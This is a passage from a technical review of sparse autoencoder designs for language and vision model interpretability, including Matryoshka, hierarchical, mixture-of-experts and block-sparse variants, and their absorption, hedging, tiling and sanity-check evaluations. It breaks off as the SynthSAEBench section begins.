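where *P*<sub>new</sub> projects onto the space spanned by the new latents and *P*<sub>rand</sub> onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. The measure uses the decoder because absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction in place and changes its encoder.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell steeply as width increased, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. The steep fall is better evidence of hedging than the failure to reach zero. Training moves latents mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot, and new latents settle along the same directions, so *h* could stay above the random baseline without any hedging.

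In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links and in links to other kinds of file.

### Balancing the levels

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE must work as narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. The innermost level in Bussmann's experiments had 2,048 latents, well within the range where *h* was high. The design therefore removes some absorption but introduces hedging.

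*Feature Hedging* proposes to use the two faults against each other. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative amount. A balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies the loss of each level by a coefficient β<sub>m</sub>, so that the two amounts roughly cancel:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \beta_m\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,L_{aux}$$

In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner coefficient of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. With a coefficient of 0, the SAE showed absorption, and when the inner latent learned only from its own level, it showed hedging. But training started from the correct solution, so the test shows that an SAE can stay near that solution without showing that it would get there from a random start.

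One coefficient can't suit children that occur at different rates. When the three children occurred with 2%, 20% and 50% of parents, the best compromise was a coefficient of 0.17, but the general latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest. Each pair of latents would need its own coefficient, which the researchers leave to future work.

For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels with 128 to 32,768 latents and made each level's coefficient a fixed multiple of the next one's. A multiple of 0.75 (coefficients of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1) worked best over ten seeds. It reduced splitting and improved single-latent classifiers compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. It also improved results on one of two concept-removal tests, but larger inner coefficients did better on the other, and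 the researchers could not explain why the tests disagreed.

Bussmann's team had tried something similar with less success. They weighted each level by the number of latents it added, which improved the language model's predictions but brought back some absorption. With their standard five levels, that scheme would give the innermost level only 1/17 of the outermost level's weight, a much steeper reduction than 0.32. They also tried blocking the outer levels' influence on the inner latents, as in the toy setting that produced hedging. Absorption fell further at low L0, but the latents became worse classifiers. Both results fit a trade-off between absorption and hedging.

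The number of levels has a similar effect. Using three levels instead of five improved predictions but increased absorption, while using ten slightly reduced absorption but made predictions and interpretability considerably worse.

### Groups with different sparsity penalties

Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, keep a single reconstruction and vary the cost of being active. Their exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE) divides the latents into five groups and gives group *k* the penalty

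$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{base} \times 0.5^k$$

The heaviest penalty is 16 times the lightest. A general feature is present on many tokens, so it incurs the smallest total penalty when its latent is in a lightly penalised group. The lighter penalty also puts less pressure on the latent to switch off.

The "short" example shows how far this can go. Let *r* be the general latent's penalty divided by the specific latent's. If the specific latent takes over a share α of the "starts with S" part, the penalty on "short" is proportional to

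$$r(1-\alpha) + \sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$$

With equal penalties, the minimum is at α = 1, which is full absorption. When *r* is below about 0.71, the minimum is at α = *r*/√(1 − *r*²). If the two latents are in neighbouring groups, *r* is 0.5 and the specific latent still absorbs a 58% share. The share falls to 26% if they are two groups apart and 6% if they are at opposite ends. Uneven penalties therefore tend to weaken the general latent rather than turn it off. This assumes that the general latent is in the lighter group, which no term in the penalty ensures. If it is in the heavier group, the incentive for absorption is even stronger than in an ordinary SAE.

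Li and Ren report less absorption while matching the reconstruction of the best SAEs. They also interpret negative correlations between groups as confirming a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, they are ambiguous at best, because the latents for a parent and its child should tend to be active together, while absorption would produce a negative correlation.

### Latents with their own sublatents

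The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the parent-child relation into the network. Each top-level latent has a small SAE of its own, whose latents stand for more specific versions of the concept. The H-SAE processes an activation as follows:

1. A top-level TopK encoder selects the 32 most active general latents.
2. For each of them, a learned matrix *V*<sub>j</sub> maps the activation into a small subspace with 4 or 8 dimensions.
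3. A small SAE *g*<sub>j</sub> with 16 or 64 sublatents encodes the result and keeps only the strongest sublatent.
4. Another matrix, *U*<sub>j</sub>, maps that sublatent's contribution back to the full space, and the decoder adds everything up.

If *T* is the set of selected top-level latents and *z*<sub>j</sub> their activation values, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in T}\Big(z_j\,d_j + U_j\,g_j(V_j\,x)\Big)$$

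In one trained H-SAE, a latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce, engagement and weddings. A sublatent can be active only when its parent is, so it can't keep the parent from activating. But one top-level latent can still absorb another. To keep the top level meaningful, the loss also includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1. The small SAEs that contain the sublatents add little computation because only 32 of them run on each token.

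The researchers trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with TopK SAEs. The H-SAEs had less absorption, and it rose more slowly with width. They also used more of the same latents for a sentence and its translation. English sentences and their French translations shared an average of 3.8 of the eight most active latents on the final token, compared with 3.1 in the TopK SAEs.

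Reconstruction improved greatly, but the comparison gives the H-SAE an advantage. It can use 32 top-level latents and one sublatent for each on a token, for a total of 64 active units, which is twice as many as a TopK SAE with the same *k*.

The loss also includes the orthogonality penalty on the top-level latents' encoder weights and decoder directions. To test whether the hierarchy depends on this penalty, the researchers trained versions with and without it on Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors, using 2,048 top-level latents with 32 sublatents each. They found no clear difference in the hierarchy or in how interpretable the latents were. In every version, the token "Queen" activated latents for kings, for women or girls, for job titles and for the letters "Qu".

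This makes it unlikely that orthogonality creates the hierarchy, but it is only weak evidence that the penalty has no effect on overlap. The researchers inspected examples and report no measurements. Whitening also changes the angles before training starts. The published formula makes the penalty tiny because it divides the square root of the summed squared overlaps by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.00001 for 2,048 random unit directions. With the weight of 0.025 used here, the penalty adds less than 0.000001 to the loss, so it is puzzling that it reduced the number of dead latents.

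### When the hierarchy doesn't fit

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts the SAE can find. The three designs here identify general features in different ways, so they fail in different cases.

| Design | Where general features should go | What can go wrong |
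|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | The early latents, because they reduce the error most | Strong or common specific features take early places, and inner latents mix correlated features |
| EWG-SAE | Lightly penalised groups, because they are active most often | A general latent in the wrong group is more likely to suffer absorption |
| H-SAE | The top level, with a fixed set of sublatents under each | A concept with two parents needs two copies |

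The H-SAE makes the strictest assumptions. One of its top-level latents represents the San Francisco Bay Area and has a sublatent for Stanford. Stanford is also a university, so storing it under a "universities" latent as well would reintroduce duplication. If it is stored only under "Bay Area", the sublatent can't activate when the "Bay Area" latent misses the threshold. Allowing only one active sublatent per parent also assumes that the specific versions of a concept exclude one another. That assumption suits dog breeds better than events such as an engagement and a divorce, which one sentence can mention together.

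*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared all three designs on images, using activations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 and from Gemma 4, a Google model that also accepts images. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents and 64 active units, counting sublatents. The table shows explained variance.

| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
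|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.0% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Matryoshka | 89.3% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| EWG-SAE | 86.4% | 69.6% | 81.5% |
| H-SAE | 88.6% | 73.5% | 78.3% |

The H-SAE's advantage in reconstruction disappears when the numbers of active units are equal. However, this comparison used image activations and an H-SAE with only 361 top-level latents, compared with as many as 16,000 in the original experiments.

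To judge the hierarchies, Grandien and colleagues linked a general latent (the parent) to a specific one (the child) if the parent was active during at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. For the H-SAE, they used its built-in links. They then checked whether each child was more specific than its parent, that is, activated by images that were more alike. The ordinary TopK SAE did well on this test, the EWG-SAE did no better, and the Matryoshka SAE was near chance. In the H-SAE, almost no child was more specific than its parent.

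The test is harder on the H-SAE because it counts all 5,776 of the H-SAE's links, but for the other SAEs it counts only pairs that already behave somewhat like parent and child. Even so, the H-SAE's children did not narrow their parents' meaning in this test, although a design that fixes the links in advance should produce children that do.

The researchers also found what they call soft absorption, which resembles the partial absorption in Chanin's toy model. When parent and child latents were both active, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger. The Matryoshka SAE and the H-SAE still showed this effect, although both had less full absorption.

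A Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size did better in these tests. The SAE has to reconstruct each input with its 64 strongest latents, again with its 128 strongest, and so on. It was the only design to produce many links beyond two levels, such as birds, then chickens, then roosters and hens. It also placed swimming pools and billiard tables under a common "pool" latent. CLIP learned from captions, so it may well represent the two as related because they share a word. If so, the SAE has described the model correctly, even though the grouping makes little sense as a hierarchy of things.

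A plausible tree of latents does not prove that the model has a hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a test in which the latents formed a hierarchy even though the labels had no parent-child relations. The hierarchy came from the geometry of the regions where the latents were active.

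## Partitioning latents into experts and blocks

Matryoshka and similar SAEs divide a dictionary by how general its latents are. Researchers have also divided dictionaries to save computation by using only some of the latents on each token, which creates duplicate latents. Another approach is to divide the latents into small blocks that turn on and off together, so one block can represent a feature with several dimensions.

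### One expert per token

A TopK SAE multiplies each activation by the encoder weights of every latent, although it keeps only *k* of the results. For GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and 24,576 latents, that takes about 19 million multiplications per token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, cut this cost by dividing the latents among small SAEs called experts. With 32 experts, the encoder needs only about 0.6 million multiplications. The Switch SAE works as follows:

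1. A router, which is one small layer of learned weights, gives each expert a probability.
2. The most probable expert, *i*\*, encodes and reconstructs the activation as an ordinary TopK SAE would.
3. The SAE multiplies the expert's output by the expert's probability, so that training can adjust the router as well.

With *E*<sub>i</sub> for expert *i* and *b* for a learned offset, the reconstruction is

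$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b) + b$$

An extra loss spreads tokens about equally among the experts. For *N* experts it is *N* Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>*P*<sub>i</sub>, where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert *i* and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the average probability assigned to that expert. With two experts and *P*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub>, the loss is 1 if each gets half of the tokens and 1.64 if one gets 90%.

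Suppose the router sends text about science to one expert and text about sport to another. Plural nouns occur in both, so each expert needs its own "plural" latent with the same decoder direction. No division of the latents avoids this duplication completely, because features don't fall into groups that never occur together. A penalty on similar directions would make matters worse by pushing at least one of the two latents away from the plural direction, since that latent's expert can't use the other one instead.

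Mudide and colleagues counted near-duplicates in SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with none in the TopK SAE. The share was lower at higher L0. The share of capacity wasted is somewhat smaller, since one latent of each duplicate pair is still useful. The experts specialised only partly. In an SAE with 16 experts, every pair of experts was more alike than random groups of latents from a TopK SAE.

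At equal width, the Switch SAE reconstructs slightly less well than a TopK SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, it explained 95.5% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 96.1%. The gap was wider on the output of a single GPT-2 component (73.3% against 78.2%). But a Switch SAE could often match a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute, so someone with a fixed amount of compute might accept the duplicates.

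### Several experts at once

If the duplicates arise because each token reaches only one expert, sending each token to more experts could reduce them. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sends each token to at least two experts and keeps the largest activations across all of them. A single "plural" latent can then be active alongside the latents of either the science expert or the sport expert. The paper's Scale SAE divides 24,576 latents among 64, 128 or 256 experts and uses 2, 4 or 8 experts per token.

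They also added feature scaling, which changes the encoder weights within each expert. If *W* holds an expert's encoder weights and *W̄* is their average over its latents, the expert uses

$$\widehat{W} = \overline{W} + (1 + \omega)(W - \overline{W})$$

where ω is a learned number, which always became positive in training. Two latents with encoder weights (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the average (1, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.92. With ω = 1, their weights become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), and the similarity falls to 0.72.

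It is unclear why this should help. Scaling doesn't let the encoder compute anything new, because training could reach the same weights by changing *W* directly, so it can only change the course of training. Scaling also leaves exact copies within an expert identical.

Xu and colleagues report that at an L0 of 16, feature scaling more than halved the share of latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Their abstract reports that the complete method reduced redundancy by 99% compared with earlier multi-expert SAEs. If that reduction applied to the 5 to 10% of latents with such close neighbours in the Switch SAEs, at most 0.1% of all latents would still have one. Some latents still had redundant meanings. For example, two latents in the same expert that both represented Apple, the company, activated on the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit.

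The ablations suggest that activating a second expert matters most. Models with one active expert trained unstably and reconstructed poorly, while those with two or more performed about equally well.

The comparison with other designs is less informative. At an L0 of 64, the Scale SAE's squared error was 42% below that of the next best SAE. But to equalise compute, the researchers gave the TopK baseline only 768 latents, the same as GPT-2's number of dimensions. Their Switch SAE had 32 times as many latents and still didn't beat that baseline. Mudide's Switch SAEs had beaten TopK at equal compute, so the researchers' version may have trained poorly.

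### A circle of colours

Some overlap comes from the features themselves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a curved surface, with hue running around a circle and lightness as another dimension. Weekdays form a ring, and ages and temperatures follow curves. The model seems to use these shapes, because its predictions changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday".

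An ordinary latent can represent how strongly a feature is present, but a hue also has a position on a circle. Suppose this circle has radius 1 and lies in a plane. The table compares four ways to represent a hue.

| Decoder directions | Highest similarity between neighbours | Active on each hue | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, evenly spaced | 0.97 | 1 latent | 0.017 |
| 4, at right angles | 0 | 1 latent | 0.5 |
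| 4, at right angles | 0 | up to 2 latents | 0 |
| 2, at right angles, in one block | 0 | 1 block | 0 |

In the first row, each latent covers a small range of hues, as in Michaud and colleagues' toy data. Researchers call this tiling. Making the directions orthogonal raises the largest error about thirtyfold if only one latent can be active.

With two active latents the error disappears, but the dictionary still has no single unit for hue. Hue is split across four latents, each active on half of the circle, and nothing in the dictionary groups them. An orthogonality penalty can therefore remove the overlap without making the feature easier to find. A block that allows negative values needs two directions instead of four, and the pair of values gives the hue.

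Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures such a feature if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. In synthetic data with 128 dimensions and 512 latents, capture was best when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, latents were shared among several unrelated features, and when more were active, many of them were redundant. In the SAEs they studied in practice, some latents tiled a feature while others spanned it.

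### Why sparse codes favour tiling

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many latents tiling requires. Suppose that a feature fills *d* dimensions, has strength *t*, and may use at most *k* latents on any input. If *k* is smaller than *d*, the number of latents *N* needed to keep the error below ε satisfies

$$N \;\geq\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

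for some constant *C*. On a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes twice as many latents. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent, it takes four times as many. Once *k* reaches *d*, however, *d* latents suffice for perfect reconstruction.

An SAE with a high enough L0 could therefore avoid tiling, but tiling still lowers the L1 penalty, just as a merged "red square" latent does. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for small enough λ, adding any other direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even if the dictionary already has an orthogonal basis for that subspace.

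On a circle, if the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute activations, the penalty shrinks both basis values by λ and leaves an error of (λ, λ). This error points along the diagonal and has length 1.41λ, so slightly activating a diagonal latent reduces the error term at a rate of 1.41λ while raising the penalty at a rate of only λ. The proof covers L1 but not TopK, where the benefit of tiling depends on how scarce active latents are.

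This makes a theorem by Bhalla's team less reassuring. They show that an idealised sparse code captures a *d*-dimensional feature if *d* of the latents span its subspace and the dictionary's worst-pair coherence is below 1/(2*d* − 1). For a circle, *d* is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with orthogonal directions for the circle could stay below this limit, but L1 training creates an incentive to add latents between those directions.

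### Subspace-Aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi's own design, SASA, applies sparsity to blocks of latents instead of single latents. Each block has *r* latents, whose values can be negative. On each token, the SAE keeps the *s* blocks whose vectors of latent values have the largest Euclidean norms. There is no sparsity penalty within a block, so using all its dimensions is penalized no more than using one.

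The decoder directions in a block don't have to be orthogonal. Instead, a penalty discourages the block from using more dimensions than it needs:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*$$

Here *E*<sub>k</sub> and *D*<sub>k</sub> are block *k*'s encoder and decoder weights. The nuclear norm ‖·‖<sub>\*</sub> adds up how strongly their product acts along each of its dimensions. A block that copies everything in one plane has a nuclear norm of 2. If two blocks split the hues, each would still need both dimensions of the plane, so their nuclear norms would add up to 4.

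That is the idea behind their main theorem, which applies when the data contain a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, each block has at least *d* latents, and only one block can be active. If λ is positive but below *t*²/*d*, every solution with the lowest possible loss uses the same block for almost all inputs, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem doesn't cover activations that combine several features or guarantee that training will reach such a solution.

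In tests with known features, the penalty only partly adjusted the number of dimensions each block used to match its feature. Blocks matched to one-dimensional features used about 4.2 dimensions with the penalty and 7.1 without it, while those matched to eight-dimensional features still used 7.9 with the penalty.

For GPT-2, the researchers trained SASA with 4,096 blocks of six latents each, with 20 blocks active. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. The table gives averages over three seeds. The families are ten sets of related words, such as weekdays, countries and animals.

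| Measure | SASA | Best of the other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The best evidence for blocks is their accuracy in identifying family members. Dalili and Mahdavi gave a simple classifier either one block or up to six ordinary latents, and SASA's block contained much more information about which weekday or country was present. The family absorption scores are a less fair comparison, because the test treats a block of six as one unit but counts ordinary latents one at a time. With blocks of two latents, family absorption was 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE.

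First-letter absorption is a fairer comparison because the researchers scored it on single latents in every design. But the Matryoshka SAE did no better than BatchTopK on this measure, although Matryoshka SAEs nearly eliminated absorption in several earlier experiments on Gemma-2-2B. A better-trained Matryoshka baseline might narrow SASA's advantage.

Blocks can also be harder to label. One six-dimensional block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions within it. The block could represent one broad feature of time or several features that happen to share it, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between these cases.

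In Mistral-7B, another block represented the 12 months as a complete ring. In prompts that called for a month, removing the activation's component in that block's subspace lowered the model's probability of naming one from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the subspace raised that probability from 6% to 79%, while control vectors had little effect. The block therefore affects whether the model names a month, but these probabilities are totals for all 12 months, so they don't show that position within the block determines which month the model names.

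### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, arrived at a similar design for vision models. They first asked which penalty would suit activations built from multi-dimensional features. Suppose that each block is active with probability π, that an active block's values fall anywhere in a ball of volume *V* with equal probability, and that the activation contains Gaussian noise of variance σ². For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code minimises

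$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right)$$

where *z*<sub>g</sub> is the list of values in block *g*. Activating a block changes the code's prior probability by the same factor wherever its values lie in the ball. The penalty therefore counts blocks and ignores how many latents within them are in use. This proposition identifies the right penalty if activations have this structure, but it doesn't show that they do.

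The researchers built three block-sparse featurizers. One has separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps the *k* strongest blocks. Another penalizes the blocks' lengths instead of using a fixed *k*. In the Grassmannian version, the decoder directions within each block have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the encoder uses the same directions multiplied by one learned number. Training restores the right angles every 20 steps.

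Unlike in OrtSAE, orthogonality here applies only within a block, where it makes the norm of the block's values equal the norm of the vector the block adds to the reconstruction. Directions in different blocks can still overlap. The individual directions within a block have no special meaning, because rotating them together and adjusting the values gives the same reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore interpret a block by looking at the cloud of vectors it produces.

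On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and similar shapes, the best-matching block reconstructed 93 to 97% of a feature's variance, compared with about 53% for the best-matching latent of a TopK SAE. This comparison favours blocks because a single direction can account for at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle, however well the SAE as a whole reconstructs them.

For DINOv3, a vision model whose true features are unknown, the researchers compared how many bits each code needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Many of those bits identify the active units. Specifying 48 of 24,576 latents takes about 497 bits, while specifying 16 of 8,192 blocks of three takes about 164. The total also includes the activation values, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. For the Grassmannian version, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and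 blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. The version with separate encoder weights had its lowest total with blocks of one to three dimensions, so the best block size depends partly on the design.

The clearest example of tiling comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curves at different angles. Each of these neurons, like each latent of an ordinary SAE, responds to a narrow range of angles. A single Grassmannian block with 16 dimensions was active at every angle and reproduced the full circle. About 59% of its variance followed the angle itself, and another 30% followed patterns that repeat two or three times per turn. These repeating patterns almost vanished when the researchers fed the same block a plain circle with added noise, so they come from the network, not the block.

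Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks don't suit language as well as vision. SASA's results suggest that some language features, such as months, do fit blocks, but they don't show how common such features are.

### Features that still split

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) re-examined the Grassmannian version on synthetic data in 128 dimensions, with 64 straight-line features and 64 curved ones. Each input combined four features. The featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four, so its settings matched the data almost perfectly.

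On average, the best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance. A single latent in an SAE of the same size recovered 36%, but grouping the SAE's latents after training, by when they were active, raised this to 65%. Grouping therefore provides much of the benefit of blocks without training a new kind of SAE. When features were correlated, grouping recovered only 59%, while blocks still recovered 77%.

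Some features still split between blocks, almost always two. This happened even when the features were independent and when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so a simple lack of capacity does not explain the splitting.

The two halves of a split feature ended up almost orthogonal. Early in training, their blocks overlapped more than random blocks, but the overlap shrank as each block learned the part of the feature that the other missed. Measuring the similarity between blocks in the finished dictionary would therefore not reveal the split.

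Blocks also merged features. Up to three straight-line features shared one three-dimensional block, which can represent them separately without added penalty. Four attempts to fix this by offering blocks of different sizes failed. Larger blocks tended to have greater lengths and so were selected, and correcting for size caused one-dimensional blocks to be selected too often.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried a penalty like OrtSAE's and found it too indiscriminate early in training, when many blocks that will later represent different features still overlap. Their alternative, Tournament Top-K, changes which blocks can be active together:

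1. Rank the blocks by length on the current input and accept the strongest.
2. Go down the ranking. If a block's overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block. Otherwise, accept it.
3. Stop when *k* blocks are accepted.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other from then on.

Two blocks that share a feature can no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole feature. This makes them more similar, until their overlap passes 0.5 and one of them drops out. The method removes the redundancy by first increasing the overlap, whereas an orthogonality penalty reduces it.

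On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. The researchers based its thresholds on how blocks behave in the same kind of toy data, and they report no such test on a real model. The problem also occurs outside toy data. In block-sparse featurizers trained on DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the features tested were split among several blocks, and an effect appeared only when quite a few blocks were removed at once.

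## Tests against known features and random dictionaries

Nearest-neighbour similarity, the clustering coefficient and the meta-SAE all compare an SAE's latents with one another rather than with the language model's features. An SAE could therefore do well on all three without having found any of those features.

### Rotated and random dictionaries

Suppose that an SAE's decoder directions match the model's features exactly, and that someone then rotates the whole dictionary with a random orthogonal matrix *R*, which preserves every length and angle. The new Gram matrix is

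$$(R\,W_{dec})^{\top}(R\,W_{dec}) = W_{dec}^{\top}R^{\top}R\,W_{dec} = W_{dec}^{\top}W_{dec}$$

Rotating a dictionary at random preserves all the similarities between its latents, and any score that depends only on them, but the directions no longer match the features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used such a rotation as a control when they compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three different seeds. About 64% of the latents in one SAE had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both of the others, but none did when the dictionary they were compared with was randomly rotated.

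Random directions score better than trained dictionaries on these measures. The table compares dictionaries of 65,536 directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The values for random directions were calculated, and the others come from the OrtSAE experiments on layer 20.

| Dictionary | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Variance explained by a meta-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 |
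| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 |
| Random directions | about 0.09 | about 0.25 |

The clustering coefficient of random directions would also be close to zero, because two neighbours of a random direction are almost never neighbours of each other. A penalty that lowers these scores therefore makes the dictionary more like an untrained one. To test whether the penalty also moves the dictionary towards the features, researchers need either data with known features or a random baseline.

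Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders against both known features and random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The paper has the same six authors as *OrtSAE*, but they did not run either test on OrtSAE.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

For the synthetic test, Korznikov's team drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. Each input was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. The researchers measured recovery by each feature's cosine similarity to the nearest latent and counted 0.8 or more as a good match.

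When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. This is surprising because the number of active features varied from input to input, which should suit BatchTopK better. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

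In a second version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the average error.

The true features in this test overlap considerably. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.35 to its nearest neighbour among 3,199 others. A penalty that pushed the average nearest-neighbour similarity much below that would push the latents away from the true features.

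Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and recovery in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The data had 256 features, some in parent-child pairs, in 64 dimensions. None of 200 training runs recovered every feature. Even in the best setting, only 3.6% of features had a latent of their own with a similarity of at least 0.95, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. That accuracy is less impressive than it seems because the average input contained between four and eight features but activated at least 75 latents, more than the number of dimensions.

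None of these runs merged a parent with its child either. With two features, the merged solution provably has the lowest loss, so training doesn't always reach the lowest-loss dictionary. This weakens any prediction about composition or absorption based only on comparing losses.

### Directions frozen at random

A language model's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose learning was restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A third kept the encoder weights fixed and learned the thresholds and decoder.

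The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Classification is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept; guessing would give 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

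| SAE | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, random in all directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The third row shows how a random dictionary performs. Its best latents classify concepts almost as well as those of a trained SAE, because classification only requires learning when each latent should be active, and the encoder is still trained to do that. But the random dictionary explains only half as much variance as the trained SAE, and its editing score is much lower. Trained directions therefore matter for explaining variance and for editing, even though measures of overlap would rank the random dictionary first.

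The soft-frozen SAE did much better, and written descriptions predicted its latents' activity nearly as well as for the trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov's team regard its directions as close to random and calculate that they have practically no chance of matching a given feature. That calculation concerns close matches. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach

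$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with any feature at right angles to that starting point. Without training, the nearest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. The soft-frozen latents therefore had plenty of room to learn. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and with that limit the SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.681 on editing.

The abstract's claim that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is also too strong. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at classification in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. With three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. Editing scores can also be close even when one SAE is much worse on the other measures. In Llama, one frozen SAE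 explained none of the variance and classified at chance, but scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Random directions are nearly orthogonal, so most overlap must develop as the directions move. An orthogonality penalty might keep overlap low partly by holding directions near where they started. Measuring how far OrtSAE's decoder directions move during training would show whether this happens.

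### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The program generates each input as follows:

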